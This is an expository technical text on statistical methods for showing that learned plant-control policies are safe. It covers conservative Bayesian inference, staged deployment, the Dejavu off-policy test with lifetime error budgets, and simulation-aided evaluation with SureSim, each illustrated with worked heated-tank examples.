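Bayesian inference is the natural tool for combining an operating record with other knowledge, but it requires a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend so many numbers. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements that the evidence can support, then takes the lowest confidence given by any prior that agrees with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from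 Operational Testing*. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the worst-case result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor's statements become more complete.

Here is how it works for plant B alone. Tests and simulations have made an engineer 80% confident that the policy fails on at most 1 in 10,000 disturbances. The owner only needs the rate to be below 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, because an unacceptable policy is hardest to detect when it barely misses the target. After $n$ disturbances without a failure,

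$$\text{confidence}=\frac{0.8\times0.9999^n}{0.8\times0.9999^n+0.2\times0.999^n}$$

After 200 disturbances, confidence has risen from 80% to 83%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,730 disturbances, compared with about 3,000 for the zero-failure bound. The engineer's earlier work reduces the testing needed by over a third, but only if the initial 80% was justified.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended the approach to a system that replaces an older one and that people think is better. A retrained policy that replaces its predecessor on plant B would be such a case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the same mathematics covers an unchanged system that moves to a new environment. In both cases the assessor adds a statement that the new situation is probably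 no worse than the old one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They use the same 80% confidence for each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. They report that, with 200 quiet traffic scenarios in summer, adding 1,000 quiet winter scenarios raises the confidence in the summer claim from 84% to 90%. These figures look too high. The method is supposed to report the lowest value that the listed statements allow, and those statements also allow a prior that gives about 83% without the winter record and 85% with it.

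That pessimistic prior assigns a 10% probability to the car never failing in winter but just missing the target in summer. Failure-free winter driving cannot reduce that probability, however long it continues, so a long record in the old environment provides little evidence about the new one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the lower figures give at most about 160.

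For a controller, the hard part is defending the claim that plant B is no worse than plant A. In the car example, the 90% is based on adverse scenarios making up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. That difference is a reason to expect summer to be easier, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 90%. On the heated tank, an engineer could make a good case for the claim if the new plant had a lower gain and a shorter delay than plant A, since both changes make the loop more stable. The claim is false for the original plant B, so the calculation would produce a credible-looking percentage from a mistaken belief.

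### Starting small

An owner can justify operation one short period at a time, rather than justifying ten years of it on the first day. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument with airliners. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, whereas testing before certification might provide only about a thousand. But certification initially needs enough confidence only for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

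Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, develop this into an approach for introducing autonomous vehicles while keeping the risk of accidents acceptable. The owner of several similar plants could do the same by running the policy on one plant for a month, then a full year, and only then moving it to the next.

Relying on operating experience alone would make the move very slow. After 840 hours without a takeover, the chance of one in the next 28 hours would still be about 10% if the rate were at its upper limit. The early steps therefore have to depend on other evidence, or on limits and fallbacks that keep the consequences of a takeover small.

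### Testing a policy on the incumbent's data

Collecting operating experience with a policy normally requires letting it run the plant. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a test, Dejavu, that bounds a new policy's expected cost before the policy runs the plant. The test uses only records of a safe incumbent running the real plant.

The cost could be 1 for each minute the tank is more than 3 °C too hot and 0 for every other minute. The owner sets a limit $\ell$ on the expected total cost of a run. The new policy, called the candidate, is safe in this sense if its expected total cost is at most $\ell$.

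The method relies on an incumbent that varies its actions at random, and so sometimes does what the candidate would have done. Say the incumbent opens the valve by 1% or 2% with equal probability, and 40% of the runs with the larger opening end with a cost of 1. The rest cost nothing. The candidate would choose the larger opening only a quarter of the time. Each run gets a weight, which is the candidate's probability of the recorded action divided by the incumbent's:

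- A run with the 2% opening has a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.
- A run with the 1% opening has a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5.

Half the runs have the larger opening, so the average weighted cost is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. This equals the candidate's expected cost (0.25 × 0.4), calculated without running the candidate. The incumbent's average cost is 0.2.

When a run has many steps, the weights multiply. The test calculates

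$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min(\rho_{0:t},\,\rho_{\max})\,c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $\rho_{0:t}$ is the product of the weights up to that step, and $H$ is the number of steps. The cap $\rho_{\max}$ keeps a single run from dominating the average. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so later costs count for less.

To get from these values to an upper bound, the test bets that the average of $X$ is below some value $m$. It keeps the same kind of running product as the barrier monitor described earlier. Each run multiplies the product by $1+\lambda(m'-Y)$, where $m'$ and $Y$ are $m$ and $X$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the product reaches $1/\alpha$, the test rules out $m$ and every higher average. The bound $U_n$ is the highest average that it hasn't ruled out after $n$ runs. The candidate replaces the incumbent if

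$$U_n+c_{>H}\le\ell$$

The term $c_{>H}$ is the most that the candidate could cost after the last recorded step.

As with that monitor, the error probability is at most $\alpha$ however often the engineer checks the results, so the test can stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary 95% confidence interval, stopping at the first favourable result would push the error probability above 5%.

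### One error budget for all later updates

A policy that gets monthly updates needs a new test every month, and the error probabilities add up. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix a total error probability for the policy's whole life and divide it among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which sum to 1. With a total of 7.5%, the simplest scheme allows the first three tests error probabilities of 3.75%, 1.25% and 0.63%.

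Tests with smaller shares of the error allowance need more data, so when a candidate passes, the method adds its share to the next test's. The guarantee still holds because promoting a safe candidate isn't an error and so uses none of the allowance. If every candidate passes, the allowance for each test settles at about 4.8% instead of shrinking to zero. When a candidate fails, the next one can use the same runs, provided its developers used neither those runs nor the earlier result.

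Tangri and Calliess add 2.5% for the possibility that the original incumbent was unsafe. The probability that any policy ever put into service exceeds the cost limit is then at most 10%, however many updates there are. This guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator used to train the candidates. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass, but it doesn't make a wrong promotion more likely.

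### Results on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to reach a goal without entering hazards, and a walk across a frozen lake with icy patches. The "real" environments were also simulations, deliberately less forgiving than the training simulations. The running robot's motors, for example, were 10% to 30% stronger than in training. Each method had 20 training runs per task.

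| Method | How it updates the policy | Within the cost limit? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation, then applies the test | Yes | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Trains in simulation with a penalty for uncertainty, no test | Yes | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | Trains on real data, then applies an older test | Yes | Barely improved |
| CPO | Learns directly in the real environment | Often not | Highest |

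SPiDR used no real data during training, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty on trial runs in each "real" environment. On an actual plant, those trial runs could be dangerous.

Dejavu was safe, but it needed a lot of data. It used an average of 9.6 million steps on the running robot, 8.7 million on the goal task and 0.8 million on the lake. At one step a minute, that would be about 18 years, 16 years and 18 months. Those totals cover a series of updates, but even a single test takes many steps. Based on the formula and settings in the paper, the first test on the running robot needs about 425 runs of 1,000 steps, even for a candidate that never incurs any cost.

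The runs also didn't quite meet the theorem's assumption that the weights never reach the cap. Capping makes the test underestimate the candidate's cost. Tangri and Calliess report that 98% of the total weight remained after capping on the lake, 92% on the goal task and 80% on the running robot, compared with 100% if the assumption held. If 80% applied to every step, the test could underestimate the cost by up to 20, when the limit was only 5. The real error was probably much smaller, since products of many weights are more likely to reach the cap late in a run, when discounting has made the costs small. The policies did stay safe, but on the running robot this is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

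### Would the test work on a process plant?

A PI controller always makes the same move in the same situation. If the candidate would make any other move, the incumbent's records contain no example of it, so the weight is undefined. The engineer would have to add random variation to the valve, much like the test signal in a plant test.

Even then, the candidate has to stay very close to the incumbent. Suppose the added variation has a standard deviation of 0.5% of valve opening, and each run lasts a day, with one move per minute. To keep the product of the 1,440 weights within a factor of about 3 in a typical run, the candidate's moves can differ from the incumbent's by only about 0.013% of valve opening, which is rarely a large enough change to justify the effort.

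If the candidate differs much more than that, the test can fail dangerously. Nearly all the weights are then close to zero, so the estimated cost is too, and the test may promote the candidate regardless of how it would affect the plant. The theorem's assumptions exclude this case, but the procedure doesn't check for it. Anyone using the test should reject a candidate when the total weight is far below its expected value.

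The runs also have to be independent, with starting conditions drawn the same way each time. A distillation column that operates for a year without stopping provides one run. Cutting that run into days doesn't help much, because each day starts where the previous one ended. The plant also has to stay the same, but heating surfaces foul and seasons change, so data from spring may not describe the plant that the candidate controller takes over in August. Tangri and Calliess name both problems as limitations and leave continuously operating systems to future work.

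The guarantee also applies only to average performance, so a candidate controller can satisfy it and still badly spoil an occasional run. With one-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, an overheated minute four hours into a run counts for only 9% as much as one at the start. To give later overheating more weight, the engineer would need a discount factor closer to 1, and the test would then require more data.

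The best fit is probably a batch process in which the policy chooses set-points. Each batch starts afresh and ends with a product that passes or fails. If the policy makes eight decisions per batch, the allowed difference rises to about a third of the added variation. At one batch a day, though, 425 runs would take 14 months.

### Letting simulations replace some real trials

After the policy has started running plant B, simulated runs can make the real ones go further. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim for robot arms that pick up objects. The researchers run a small number of real trials and simulate each one with the same object in the same position. They then simulate many more cases and correct the average by the difference found in the pairs:

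$$\text{estimate}=\text{average of extra simulations}+\text{average of (real}-\text{simulated) over the pairs}$$

In one experiment, 60 real trials scored an average of 0.246 out of 1, and simulations of the same trials averaged 0.188. Another 700 simulations averaged 0.174. Adding the 0.058 difference between the paired trials to 0.174 gives an estimate of 0.232 for the real robot, though the full method combines the data slightly differently. The simulator's scores can be consistently too low or too high without biasing the estimate, because the paired trials measure that error. This takes less work than bounding the simulator's error everywhere, but it applies only to the average score under the conditions from which the researchers drew their trials.

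How much real operating experience a simulator can save depends on how well it predicts individual results. Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do.

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one task | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
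| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last row, the robot's average real score was 0.983. It succeeded almost every time, so the real scores had little variation for a simulator to predict, and including the simulations only added noise. A policy that is ready to run a plant should have serious failures so rarely that they also leave little variation to predict. SureSim is therefore unlikely to shorten the 30 event-free years needed to support a claim of one event per decade.

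Combining real and simulated days could be more useful for quantities that change from day to day, such as steam consumption. If a simulator of plant B correctly predicts which days will need more steam, adding many simulated days to a few weeks of real operation could give a tighter estimate than the real days alone. The engineer would have to choose the real days at random from the conditions of interest, since data from a few weeks in March can't correct the simulator's errors for July.

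An owner comparing the policy with the incumbent can also save time by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares two robot policies using the same kind of betting as Dejavu. After each pair of trials, the evidence for the new policy grows if it scored higher and shrinks if it scored lower. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and it separated the policies sooner with graded scores than with plain success or failure. On plant B, that favours comparing steam use or temperature error over counting takeovers. The trials still have to be independent, so an owner who alternates the controllers should let the plant settle after each handover.
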